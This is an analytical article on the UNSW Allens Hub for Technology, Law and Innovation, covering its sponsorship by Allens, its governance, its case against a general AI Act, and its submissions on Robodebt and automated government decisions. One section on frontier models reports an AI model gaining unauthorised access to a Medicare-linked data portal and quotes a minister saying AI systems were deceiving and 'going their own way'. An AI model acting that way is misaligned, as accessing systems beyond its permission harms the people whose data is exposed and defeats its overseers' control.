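# The Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation at UNSW Sydney (2017–2024)

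## How the Hub was founded, funded, governed and closed

The UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation (the Hub) was a research centre at the law faculty of UNSW Sydney, the University of New South Wales. It studied how law, courts and the legal profession should respond to new technology. Allens, an Australian commercial law firm, paid for part of it and gave it its name. Lyria Bennett Moses, a UNSW legal scholar, directed it for all six and a half years, until it closed on 1 June 2024.

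The Hub worked more like a network than an institute with its own staff. Academics who already held posts at UNSW joined as members, and some of them formed research streams, themed groups that each had a leader and usually a small budget. Members published research, ran events, and wrote submissions to government consultations and parliamentary inquiries. Much of this public work concerned artificial intelligence (AI): whether Australia needed a law specifically for AI, what rules should govern automated decisions by government agencies and police, and how judges and lawyers should use AI. Because the work was meant for governments and courts, it matters who funded it and who had a say in running the Hub.

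### From launch to closure

The idea for the Hub came partly from the legal profession. The Law Society of New South Wales, which represents the state's solicitors, had held an inquiry into the future of law and innovation. In an article that UNSW Law reposted, Chris Merritt of *The Australian* described the Hub as a response to one of the inquiry's key recommendations. George Williams, then UNSW's dean of law, had taken part in the inquiry.

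The Hub gave its start date as 1 November 2017, and the university and its two sponsors announced it on 24 November. Allens said that 22 UNSW academics would work with the firm's staff. The Law Society of NSW's *New innovation and technology hub* (2017) described Bennett Moses as leading 21, probably the same group without her. The Hub formally launched in March 2018; the notice on its website, UNSW Allens Hub's *Allens Hub officially launches with 10 research streams* (2018), is dated 16 March. Allens described ten new streams alongside the FLIP Stream, the Law Society's project on the future of the legal profession, but its list contains only ten streams including FLIP. The other nine ranged from financial technology and cybersecurity to the legal status of robots and the protection of migrant workers.

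Allens' first three-year term ended towards the end of 2020, during the pandemic. The Allens Hub's *Annual Report* for that year said renewal talks were still under way. By then the campus had closed, and the Hub had cut funding for two streams and withdrawn it from a third. The second three-year term did not begin until June 2021. The delay also slowed the Hub's governance, as its advisory board, which normally met three times a year, met only once in 2021, after the firm had renewed.

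The Hub closed when that second term ended on 1 June 2024. A Hub newsletter had carried an update on the closure on 30 November 2023. In the UNSW Allens Hub's last *Annual Report* (2024), the directors thank Allens for financial and intellectual support but give no reason for the end of the sponsorship, and neither the firm nor the university appears to have explained it publicly. The dates are consistent with a contract that expired and was not renewed, but they don't show whether Allens declined to continue or the university chose not to ask. Allens was probably the only sponsor left by then, because the Law Society's five-year commitment would have run out in late 2022, and the final report describes Michael Legg as the former director of the FLIP Stream as of February 2023.

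### The money

The Law Society disclosed that it would contribute A$250,000 a year for five years, or A$1.25 million in total, all of it for the FLIP Stream. The 2017 announcements gave no figure for Allens, but one appears in the accounts at the back of the Allens Hub's *Annual Report* (2022), which cover 2020 and 2021.

| Australian dollars | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship from Allens | 0 | 276,788 |
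| Staff costs | 173,685 | 72,896 |
| Funding for research streams | 35,221 | 41,206 |
| Total spending | 219,414 | 115,866 |
| Balance at the end of the year | 150,254 | 311,080 |

The $276,788 payment arrived in June 2021 and covered the twelve months to June 2022. If Allens paid the same in each year of its second term, that term was worth about $830,000, but this is an extrapolation from one payment. The accounts show nothing from Allens for 2020, though the firm may well have paid for part of that year in advance, since the Hub entered 2020 with $366,974 in hand. The Hub ran on those savings and spent well over half of them before the firm renewed. It spent little even in 2021, when it had new money, and a note to the accounts attributes this to "uncertainty around sponsorship renewal". The Hub's central budget therefore depended on Allens, and the accounts show no cash from the university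 in 2020 or 2021.

The sponsorship bought little, at least directly. In 2021 the Hub had 49 members and spent $72,896 on staff, which can only have covered a small fraction of the members' salaries. Staff costs had been higher in 2020, probably because the Hub had its own research fellow, Monika Zalnieriute, until August. The budget paid for things like an administrator for three days a week and seed money for streams. An academic who fell out with Allens would have kept their job but lost some event funding and perhaps a research assistant.

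Members also raised money elsewhere, and at least one of these grants was larger than the payment Allens made in June 2021 for a year's support. The final report lists $341,374 from the Australian Research Council for work related to the right to repair stream, €150,000 from the Lithuanian Research Council for the AI decision-making stream, and $250,000 from a New South Wales government fund for the access to justice stream. Amelia Thorpe, a member who works on urban governance, won $100,000 from the James Martin Institute, a policy body. The Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre supported another line of work and a research fellow. Grants of this kind are tied to particular projects and could not keep the Hub itself open, which may be why a centre with so much outside funding still closed when one sponsor's term expired.

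### Who ran it, and how independent it was

The Hub's governance complicates the claim on its archived home page that it was "an independent community of scholars".

Decisions went through a steering committee, the Hub's primary governance body, which oversaw annual plans, major activities and the budget, including how much each research stream received. Allens sat on the committee and used it as the main channel for giving "advice, direction and feedback", so the sponsor helped supervise how its own money was spent. The word "direction" suggests that Allens' role went beyond offering opinions.

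UNSW held a majority on the committee in 2017, 2020 and 2021, with four members to Allens's one. The Allens member in 2017 was Anna Collyer, a partner and the firm's head of innovation. In 2020 and 2021 the committee also had a member from the Law Society, for a total of six. By the Hub's last period it had shrunk to five: Bennett Moses and Justine Nolan of UNSW; Gavin Smith, then a partner at Allens; and Arcot Sowmya and Ann Tulip, whose employers the final report does not give. UNSW probably still had a majority.

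The committee's majority of university employees was also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Two of the four UNSW members in 2020 and 2021 were Bennett Moses, whose centre needed Allens to renew, and Legg, whose stream was funded by the Law Society and who reported separately to it. Both could anticipate what a sponsor might dislike without being told. But the annual reports' descriptions of the committee mention no veto for Allens, and once a stream received its money, the stream leader was responsible for it, not the firm.

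The advisory board was a separate, larger body, with 16 or 17 seats in 2020 and 2021 and a dozen members in 2023. It commented on strategy and the relevance of projects but did not run the budget. Its members over the years included two Federal Court judges, officials of the corporate regulator, company lawyers and founders of legal technology firms. Allens always had a seat, and in practice so did Linklaters, the international firm allied with Allens, but two seats carried little weight on a board that size. The board brought in outsiders who had no stake in the sponsorship, but it could not have overruled the steering committee because it only advised.

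Allens was open about what it hoped to gain from the Hub. When the firm announced it, managing partner Richard Spurio said Allens would "fast track academic research into real-world advice" for its clients. At the 2018 launch, Collyer worried that outdated law would hamper businesses' use of innovation, and said the law had to balance limiting risk against promoting innovation. Allens' clients build and buy technology, so the firm had an interest in how strictly the law treats it. This was a conflict of interest whether or not anyone at Allens acted on it.

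The Hub and the firm were also in regular contact, as most sponsored centres and their sponsors probably are. In 2021 the Hub held its first annual planning meeting with the firm, planned quarterly meetings, and postponed a new communications strategy until the two had talked. It described renewing and enriching the relationship with its sponsor as one of its priorities for the year.

None of this shows that Allens changed what anybody wrote. The annual reports record no evidence of influence, such as a stream losing its funding after a finding upset a client, or the firm cutting a paragraph from a submission. However, the Hub wrote those reports itself and was unlikely to publicise such an episode. It cut stream budgets in 2020 and gave the pandemic as the cause. Its submissions stated that the views in them were the researchers' own, which makes clear who was responsible for the text but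 not how they chose the topic.

There is some evidence that sponsorship did not influence the Hub's choice of research. Several members worked on subjects that a large commercial firm's clients might well have preferred them to avoid. One of the first streams was about whether control of data gives companies market power. Katharine Kemp, who works on competition, privacy and consumer law and became the Hub's deputy director in July 2023, published a report that year on what its title called the unfair and unsafe privacy practices of popular fertility apps. This evidence does not settle the question, because sponsorship can also discourage people from proposing projects, and annual reports would not show that.

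UNSW's RegLab, a research group that co-wrote the Hub's 2023 submissions on AI, disclosed Google as its main external funder. Google has a more direct stake in Australian AI law than Allens does, since any such law would apply to its products. The disclosure is to RegLab's credit and lets readers allow for Google's interest, but it leaves open whether the funding made a difference. The fair test is whether each argument holds up regardless of who paid. On the available evidence, "independent" seems a fair description of how individual members did their work, but it is too strong for the Hub as an organisation, which needed money from its sponsor, Allens, to exist and gave the firm a seat on the group that divided that money up.

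### Its director, its output and its successor

Bennett Moses was an associate professor when the Hub opened and a full professor by 2020. A UNSW listing for a May 2023 event also names her as the faculty's associate dean for research, and she later became a head of school. Her Hub profile lists among her interests the problems of treating "technology" as an object of regulation, the idea behind the Hub's position on AI law. She spoke for the Hub more than anyone else, in parliamentary hearings, on technical standards committees and in the press.

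By its own count, the Hub finished with 63 members, more than 400 publications and 93 submissions. Membership had grown from the original 22 to 46 in 2020 and 59 at the end of 2022. These totals are an imprecise measure of the Hub's work. Members worked on Hub projects "to varying extents", according to the 2020 and 2021 reports, and included doctoral candidates and a member of the university's legal office. The final report's publication list includes a study of solar repair in Zambia and an article on penalty clauses in Malaysian contract law, both of which could easily have been written without the Hub. The submissions for 2020 include two that members wrote for a society of the IEEE, an engineers' body. At least two documents from 2023, on vulnerability disclosure and on misinformation, appear in the final report as both publications and submissions, so the two totals may overlap.

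The Hub knew that such counts prove little about effect. In its plan for measuring impact, it distinguished activity that is easy to count from the changes it wanted, such as better laws and policies, and acknowledged that these changes are often hard to measure. The directors still wrote that some of their ideas had "seeped into law reform and policy thinking in Australia". This claim about particular laws and policies can be checked only against what governments and courts later did.

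UNSW Allens Hub (2024) released the final annual report on 11 October, four months after the closure, but deferred the last accounts until early 2025 because some money was already committed for the rest of 2024. A regional conference on law and technology, which the pandemic had delayed for years, was due in July 2025, when the Hub would no longer exist to host it. When the final financial statement came out, the UNSW Allens Hub announced in a notice that the remaining funds would go to the UNSW Public Interest Law and Tech Initiative (PILATI), which Kemp leads, but did not give the amount. PILATI describes itself in nearly the same words as the Hub did, as an independent community of scholars, but adds the aim to "advance the public interest", and its name does not include a sponsor. It says that it brings together academics, civil society, government agencies, industry and the media, with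 particular emphasis on students and early-career researchers.

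## Why the Hub opposed a law about AI as such

*Recurring Dilemmas*, a 2007 article by Bennett Moses, set out the theory behind the Hub's position on AI ten years before the Hub was founded. It broke down the familiar complaint that law lags behind technology into four kinds of problem. People may become able to do something so new that it needs its own rule. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies, as with the ownership of text that a chatbot produces. A rule may cover harmless new conduct or miss harmful new conduct. Or a rule may no longer serve its purpose, like Britain's former requirement that someone walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, which made no sense once cars were common. Only the first problem calls for a new law, and even that law need not be about a technology. For the other three, lawmakers can fix existing law.

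In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), she mostly rejected the idea that "technology" is a sensible thing to regulate. Governments regulate to prevent harms such as injury and unfairness, and these reasons hold whatever tools people use. New technology matters to lawyers because it changes what people can do, so that old rules stop working as their drafters intended. In a 2017 handbook chapter she called this socio-technical change, meaning change in tools together with the habits and institutions around them. On this view, a regulator's job is to keep the law working through such change, which seldom requires a new statute for each invention.

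### The test, and how AI fails it

The Hub put this theory to one federal department and three parliamentary inquiries in under ten months. It sent *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023) to the federal industry department on 26 July 2023, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to the South Australian parliament on 18 August, and *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) to the New South Wales parliament on 20 October. RegLab, the Google-funded research group, co-wrote all three, which share much of their wording and make essentially the same argument. The UNSW Allens Hub (2024) wrote to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 10 May 2024, three weeks before the Hub closed, this time with the university's Disability Innovation Institute.

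The Hub reasoned in much the same order each time, though it never numbered the steps of its test. It first named the harm that the law should prevent. It then asked whether the harm came from one particular technology or whether people could do the same harm by other means. It favoured defining the technology in law only if the harm came from that technology alone.

Human cloning justified a technology-specific law. Australia objected to certain techniques for producing human clones, so its law had to define and ban those techniques. The law did not prohibit the existence of human clones, since identical twins are clones too.

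In the Hub's view, AI does not warrant its own law because the harms people associate with it also occur without it. People faked photographs long before deepfakes. A few lines of ordinary code can display a message telling users to harm themselves whenever they type certain words. Robodebt produced errors at scale through explicit programming. The industry department's definition of AI made the problem worse by excluding expert systems, which apply rules written by people. Under a law with that scope, an organisation that made the same bad decisions with an expert system would have had no obligations under it. The Hub concluded that such a law would be fragile as technology changed and would "fail to deal with problems we are already facing today".

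This is a good argument against using "AI systems" to set the scope of a law on bias or error. But the test is less clear than the cloning example suggests. The Hub named two other areas where the problem and the technology coincide: biometrics for mass identification, and automated weapons that make the decision to kill. Police officers with photographs can also pick people out of a crowd, though slowly and a few at a time. If biometrics passes the test because nobody could match its scale by hand, then the speed at which generative AI produces disinformation might count too. The Hub conceded that AI accelerates disinformation but set this aside because AI is "not a necessary ingredient". Perhaps a large enough difference in scale can create a new problem, but the Hub did not say how large it would have to be.

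### The gap in discrimination law

A biased hiring filter is probably the Hub's best example. Suppose a company trains a program on records of its past hires, most of them men, and uses it to sift job applications. Australian law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as sex. The company can avoid direct discrimination by deleting each applicant's sex from the data, but the program may still favour men because other details, such as a career break, correlate with sex.

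The law also prohibits indirect discrimination, which means setting a requirement or condition that disadvantages a protected group, such as a minimum height, unless it is reasonable to do so. Indirect discrimination is harder to detect in a hiring filter that uses machine learning. As the UNSW Allens Hub explained to the New South Wales inquiry, such a system does not necessarily set a condition of being male. It weighs correlates of being male among many other variables, so a rejected woman may be unable to point to any condition that she failed. If she can, the company may answer that using a generally useful filter is reasonable. The law also did not require anyone to test such a system, which the Hub called the primary problem. A company is legally safer if it doesn't test, and deleting applicants' sex from the data makes testing harder because the company then cannot easily compare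 how the filter treats men and women.

The Hub wanted legislation to spell out when a company must test for discriminatory outcomes. The duty would cover any decision about a person that rests, even in part, on data-driven inference, which means predicting something about them from statistical patterns, whether by machine learning or older methods. An insurer using a traditional statistical table would owe the same duty as one using a neural network. Bias of this kind therefore fails the Hub's test for a law about AI, because it comes from the inference and can occur without any AI. In its Senate submission, the Hub went further and called for discrimination law to be rewritten to cover decisions by humans, machines and the two together.

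The gap may be somewhat narrower than the Hub suggested. It cited no case in which an employer defended a biased filter as reasonable, and a tribunal might well reject that defence if a fairer filter was available. The remedy would also require companies to keep sensitive data about applicants so that they could test for bias. The Hub did not discuss the tension between this and the stricter privacy law it also wanted. "Data-driven inference" fits the harm better than "AI" does, but it is also hard to define.

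### What the Hub wanted instead

The Hub wanted changes to several existing laws, not less regulation. Many companies would have found these changes together more onerous than a narrow AI Act, which counts against any suspicion that the Hub opposed an AI Act to please Allens or Google.

On privacy, the Hub wanted a broader definition of personal information, a requirement that its use be fair and reasonable, and a right for individuals to go directly to court. It also wanted to end the exemption for most businesses with an annual turnover under A$3 million. It told the South Australian inquiry that because the state had no privacy statute, residents lacked protections against their own government agencies that people in New South Wales and Victoria had. On consumer law, it wanted a ban on unfair trading that would cover manipulation even when nobody had lied. One of its examples was "margin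 optimisation", in which an insurer uses data such as a customer's behaviour on its website to estimate the highest price that person will tolerate.

The Hub also expected more from government purchasing than from ethical principles, which people can ignore without real consequences. In its view, agencies should refuse contracts that keep crucial elements of a system secret when its output affects people. Where Parliament writes a general rule, guidance can explain how the rule applies to a particular technology and point to international standards.

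Bennett Moses worked on such standards through IT-043, Standards Australia's committee on AI, and its international counterpart, SC 42, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC run jointly. The UNSW Allens Hub, which she directed, credited IT-043 with international influence, including on standards for "trustworthy" AI, so she was partly assessing her own committee. The Hub also asked the government to pay for civil society groups to join the work. The committees' focus on AI is consistent with her theory, because a standard binds nobody until a law or contract makes it binding.

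The Hub preferred Switzerland to the European Union as a foreign model. The EU's AI Act defines AI and sorts its uses into levels of risk, with duties that depend on the level. The Hub granted that the Act had merits but thought the EU was wrong to define a technology and then regulate it. The Swiss model was a position paper that rejected a general "AI law" in favour of adapting existing laws. The Hub was therefore citing people who agreed with it, without evidence from a legal system where the approach had worked.

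The Hub would ban AI as the main decision-maker where a process needs careful human judgment and a bad decision could do serious harm or burden human rights. Its suggested examples were the use of lethal force by police or the military, and formal dispute resolution, which it wanted to leave to human judges and juries. This ban fits poorly with the Hub's own test. A court that let a simple rule-based program decide cases would wrong people just as much as one that used a neural network. By the Hub's reasoning, the ban should cover every automated judge, whether or not it counts as AI.

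### The case for a dedicated Act

In September 2024, three months after the Hub closed, the federal government was moving towards regulating AI as such, which the Hub had opposed. The Australian Government (2024) consulted on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which would have required organisations to take measures such as testing their systems, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. It offered three ways to legislate: amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that other statutes would draw on, or pass a single AI Act. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said that Australians wanted stronger protections.

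In its final report of November 2024, the Senate committee recommended a single, dedicated Act to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The Act would define "high-risk" by principles, supplemented by a list of specific uses. The committee wanted that list to include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

Part of the case for such an Act is that existing discrimination and consumer laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, and mostly to the business that dealt with the victim. That business may have bought the system from an overseas developer and have no means of inspecting it. An AI Act can require the developer to test the system before selling it. Spreading the rules over many statutes also carries a risk. Mark Neely (2026) warned in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that a piecemeal regime "never feels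 urgent", because each measure looks narrow and companies then underestimate their total exposure.

The Hub could have drawn a reply from its own texts. It supported mandatory codes that regulators, companies and other interested groups would design together, and these could bind developers as well as the businesses that use their systems. It also wanted better coordination across government, so that ministers could put reforms in a sensible order. On the definition of AI, it could have said that a list of high-risk uses places the risk in the use rather than the technology. If hiring is risky enough to regulate, it is hard to see why the rules should exempt an employer who discriminates with a spreadsheet.

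That last point seems right, at least for bias and error. The Hub's argument was weaker on timing, since its programme depended on Parliament passing a series of reforms. The review of the Privacy Act ran from 2020 to 2022, and much of the reform was still unfinished years later. An imperfect AI Act in 2025 might have protected people sooner than well-designed amendments passed one at a time.

### Whether frontier models would pass

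The Senate submission covers bias, error, disinformation and the working conditions of the people who label data. It does not discuss catastrophic risk. The Hub also did not ask in 2023 whether the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, might justify a separate law. It did endorse a point from the UNSW AI Institute, a separate body at the university, that law may need special consideration where safety is at stake.

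On a strict reading, the case of a model that coaches a novice through making a biological weapon fails the test, because a textbook or a corrupt scientist could give some of the same help. On that reading, a general ban on helping people make such weapons would be enough. But that ban does little to prevent the harm once a developer has released a model that gives expert help to anyone who asks. The useful duties are to test the model's capabilities before release and to protect it from theft, which make no sense for a textbook.

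Loss of control comes closer to passing. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a speech that AI systems were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Laws against hacking generally require that a person intended the intrusion, and in a case like this there may be no such person. Ordinary software can also escape its author's control, as the Morris worm did when it spread across the early internet in 1988. Unlike a worm, which repeats what its author wrote, a capable model can find ways in that its developer never thought of.

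So the test probably does allow for a law on frontier models, provided that scale and unpredictability count. Such a law would cover a narrow class of systems rather than AI in general, and might define them by their capabilities or by the computing power used to train them. The Hub could have supported it while still opposing an Act that covered hiring filters. The Hub's warning about obsolescence would still apply, because a threshold that picks out the most powerful models one year may catch ordinary ones a few years later. Parliament would need to let a regulator update the threshold.

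### What the government did

The government dropped the idea of a general AI Act. Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister after the May 2025 election, and in August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged a pause on the guardrails until a review had found the gaps in existing law. The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's chapter on regulation, *Keep Australians safe*, leaves existing agencies responsible for AI harms in their own fields and gives an AI Safety Institute the job of testing new systems and advising those agencies.

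The Australian Government (2026) took the same position in its response to the Senate committee, dated March 2026 and presented to Parliament on 1 April. It said established laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, would "remain the foundation". The institute received A$29.8 million over four years and would not be a regulator. The government did not explicitly accept or reject a dedicated Act. It also pointed to a 2024 change to the criminal law, which made clear that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers images created or altered "using AI or other technologies". This is almost exactly the Hub's method, because the harm determines the scope of the offence.

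The government's later position matches the Hub's, but there is little sign that the Hub influenced it. The Australian Government does not mention the Hub in its response. It proposed the guardrails more than a year after the industry department received the Hub's submission, so the submission had not persuaded it by then. The government changed course later, after a new minister took office and it received advice from the Productivity Commission, which is much more influential than the Hub. The Hub may have helped make officials familiar with the argument, but nothing in the public documents shows this.

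The policy soon shifted again. Hunter Jay, in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, had complained that the government was ignoring physical safety risks and moving far too slowly. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, called this a significant shift away from voluntary instruments and existing frameworks. In September the prime minister's department (PM&C) published *Getting it right*, a consultation paper on AI training and large data centres. Neely noted that it included safety conditions for training frontier models, such as incident reporting.

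On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) described it as a response to the June incident. Xinhua reported that companies would have to accept independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls from development onwards and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. This would be technology-specific law, but for the narrow class of systems that probably passes the Hub's test. The government plans to legislate in early 2027. Parliament has also set up a joint committee on AI, which the opposition had proposed. Its remit includes the adequacy of existing laws, and it was due to report on 30 November 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

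The reforms that the Hub wanted in place of an AI Act have moved slowly. In its response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government could cite one enacted statute from the Hub's list, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. From 10 December 2026, the Act requires organisations to state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions. The Hub had already judged notice alone to be inadequate. The Act also lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy, a narrower right than the general right of action the Hub proposed. In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, listed further privacy changes among the government's aims, but these were still at the consultation stage. By late November, draft bills had come out on privacy and on a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies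 responsible for preventing online harm.

On consumer law, the July list contained only a promise to "examine options" on matters such as surveillance pricing, where a shop uses data about its customers to set prices, much as the insurers the Hub discussed did. The list did not include discrimination law. In its answer to the Senate committee, the government had named anti-discrimination law among the existing protections and proposed no duty to test a hiring filter for bias.

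## Automated decisions by government and police

The Hub's main example of harm without AI was Robodebt, a federal scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, and the government stopped using income averaging, the scheme's central method, in November 2019.

### How averaging produced false debts

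Welfare entitlements in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt compared those records with the income people had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

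Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000 in all, and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights they truthfully report no income and receive a fortnightly benefit of $550, which would fall by 60 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the system treats the person as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight without work. That income would have entitled them to only $40, so the system raises a debt of $510 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $6,630 in all, even though they owe nothing. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, pointed out in The Conversation that the assumption of steady earnings suited students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

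The Royal Commission into Robodebt described the scheme's scale in an overview, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They looked for an explanation, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left people to disprove the figures, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although it had advised them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

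### What the Hub took from Robodebt

Robodebt's calculation, which divided a number by 26, needed no machine learning, yet the scheme had most of the faults that people fear from AI: it made wrong decisions in bulk, gave no usable explanation, and kept people away from staff who could have corrected the error. The Hub often cited Robodebt because a law limited to AI would not have helped the people affected. The scheme may support the Hub's case even better than the Hub suggested, because its worst step did not depend on a computer. In 2015 staff ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data. Automation made it easy to repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

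The Hub and the Australasian Society for Computers and Law (AUSCL), a network of professionals and academics, made their joint *Submission* to the Royal Commission on 10 February 2023. Bennett Moses wrote it with Tim de Sousa of AUSCL and Pia Andrews, a specialist in public sector reform. They blamed Robodebt on "poorly designed and implemented automation" and rejected the idea that it showed automation itself to be dangerous. They proposed five criteria for automated decisions in government. The public should be able to see the rules a system applies, and to trace which rules and evidence led to a particular decision. An identifiable agency should answer for the decision, the person affected should be able to appeal, and the system should benefit the public beyond saving money.

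To show what tracing a decision would involve, they sketched the letter the department could have sent. It would have given the tax office's figure, the period over which the department had spread it, and the assumption that the person's income was constant. Anyone who had worked for half the year could have spotted the mistake at once. They also wanted the department to handle all appeals in one system, so staff would notice when thousands of people were making the same complaint.

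These measures would have helped many people, but they probably would not have stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, but ministers kept defending the scheme. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. The government changed course only after two people went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

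Publishing the rules in 2015 would have made it harder to mislead Cabinet, but by 2017 it would have told ministers little that the press had not already reported. Officials protected the scheme by hiding its legal weakness, so "poorly designed" is too mild a description, although AUSCL and the UNSW Allens Hub did also criticise a culture that put a minister's objective ahead of the law.

### When the law treats a computer's output as an official's decision

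Many federal statutes let a computer program make decisions in an official's name. The Hub's example was section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The section lets the secretary of the health department arrange for programs to make any decision the secretary may make under the Act, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own.

Clauses like section 7C have the sensible purpose of making an agency responsible for what its program decides. They avoid the result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where the Full Federal Court held that an automated letter from the tax office was not a valid decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Pintarich could not rely on the letter, although he had no way of knowing that a computer had produced it. The Hub's complaint was that these clauses require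 almost nothing of agencies in return.

Some statutes provide for a certificate that the program was "functioning correctly". The UNSW Allens Hub told the New South Wales inquiry into AI that these words fit badly with a system built to achieve a certain rate of accuracy. Suppose an agency uses machine learning to decide 100,000 claims a year, and the system achieves the 98 per cent accuracy its specification requires, getting 2,000 claims wrong. If "functioning correctly" means that the program meets its specification, an official can certify it, but the certificate does not help the people whose claims were wrongly decided. If the words mean that the program gets every case right, nobody could certify such a system. The two meanings are much closer for a program that calculates a payment from a fixed formula, since one wrong answer is usually enough to reveal a fault.

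An overall rate can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 5,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings and the system is right for only 80 per cent of them. This group would bear 1,000 of the 2,000 mistakes, although it makes up a twentieth of the claimants.

The Hub wanted the law to distinguish a program that fails to meet its specification from one that meets it and still makes mistakes. Robodebt illustrates a third possibility. Its software had many bugs, but it averaged people's incomes because officials had asked for that, and the averaging was unlawful. A certificate about the software would not have revealed this. The Hub also proposed more broadly that a statute giving legal force to a computer's output should require transparency, explanations and adequate testing, whether or not the system counts as AI, which deals with the problem better.

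### The right to reasons

Australian common law gives people no general right to reasons for a government decision, but statutes often do. For many kinds of federal decision, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act lets a person affected ask for a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons. In *Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Bennett Moses and Edward Santow, then Australia's human rights commissioner, argued for a right to reasons where government uses AI. The Hub cited the article when it told the New South Wales inquiry that government systems should be able to generate explanations that meet the standard administrative law already sets.

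That standard is hard to meet with machine learning. Suppose a model flags a claim partly because other people in the applicant's postcode have made false ones. A list of the variables that most affected the score may satisfy an engineer, but it contains no finding about the applicant. In an honest statement of reasons, the agency would have to admit that it had relied on other people's conduct, which the applicant could then challenge. AUSCL and the UNSW Allens Hub thought that systems whose outcomes nobody can explain were probably unsuitable for government decisions, including simple rule-based systems whose supplier kept the rules secret.

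A right to reasons doesn't guarantee that the reasons given are the real ones. Officials can justify a decision after making it, and software can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how a model reached its result. Santow later told a Senate committee that people should be able to understand how a system reached a decision and check whether the decision complied with the law, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. Being able to check legal compliance matters more, because it doesn't depend on the system's explanation.

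Santow also led the Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights and Technology project, and his article with Bennett Moses, the Hub's director, is the clearest connection between that project and the Hub. In its final report of 2021, the Commission recommended that government should not make administrative decisions, with or without automation or AI, if it cannot give the affected person reasons or a technical explanation. The Hub took a very similar position and also refused to limit the duty to AI. Because Santow and Bennett Moses wrote together, it is unclear from this similarity whether the Hub influenced the project or the project influenced the Hub.

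The Commission and the Hub differed more on methods. The Commission wanted legislation requiring a human rights impact assessment before government adopts AI for administrative decisions. The Hub also favoured impact assessment in its Robodebt submission, with Canada's system as a possible starting point, but for government automation generally. The Commission also proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, whereas the Hub mostly relied on existing regulators and better coordination between them. They were closer on facial recognition. The Commission wanted a moratorium on high-risk uses until Parliament had legislated, and the Hub accepted that mass biometric identification might need its own law.

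### Zalnieriute's objection

Monika Zalnieriute, who led the Hub's stream on AI decision-making, at first supported safeguards of this kind but later criticised reforms that rely on them. In 2019 she, Bennett Moses and George Williams signed the UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission to Inquiry into Centrelink's Compliance Program*, a letter, in a private capacity. They asked for automated systems that comply with the law, leave room for human judgment at key points, let people see how they work, and come with an accessible way to dispute errors. They cited Sweden's automated system for student finance as an example of better practice.

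In *Transparency-Washing in the Digital Age* (2021), Zalnieriute argued that technology companies promote transparency because it draws attention away from their power. A company can publish reports and explain its algorithms without giving up any of that power. She called the preoccupation with these measures "procedural fetishism", and later argued for substantive limits instead, including outright bans and breaking up large AI companies.

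Zalnieriute made a similar point about police in *Burning Bridges* (2021), on the first successful court challenge to live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But the court did not object in principle to scanning crowds. The police could write better rules and continue scanning, so in her view the judgment made this kind of surveillance more legitimate.

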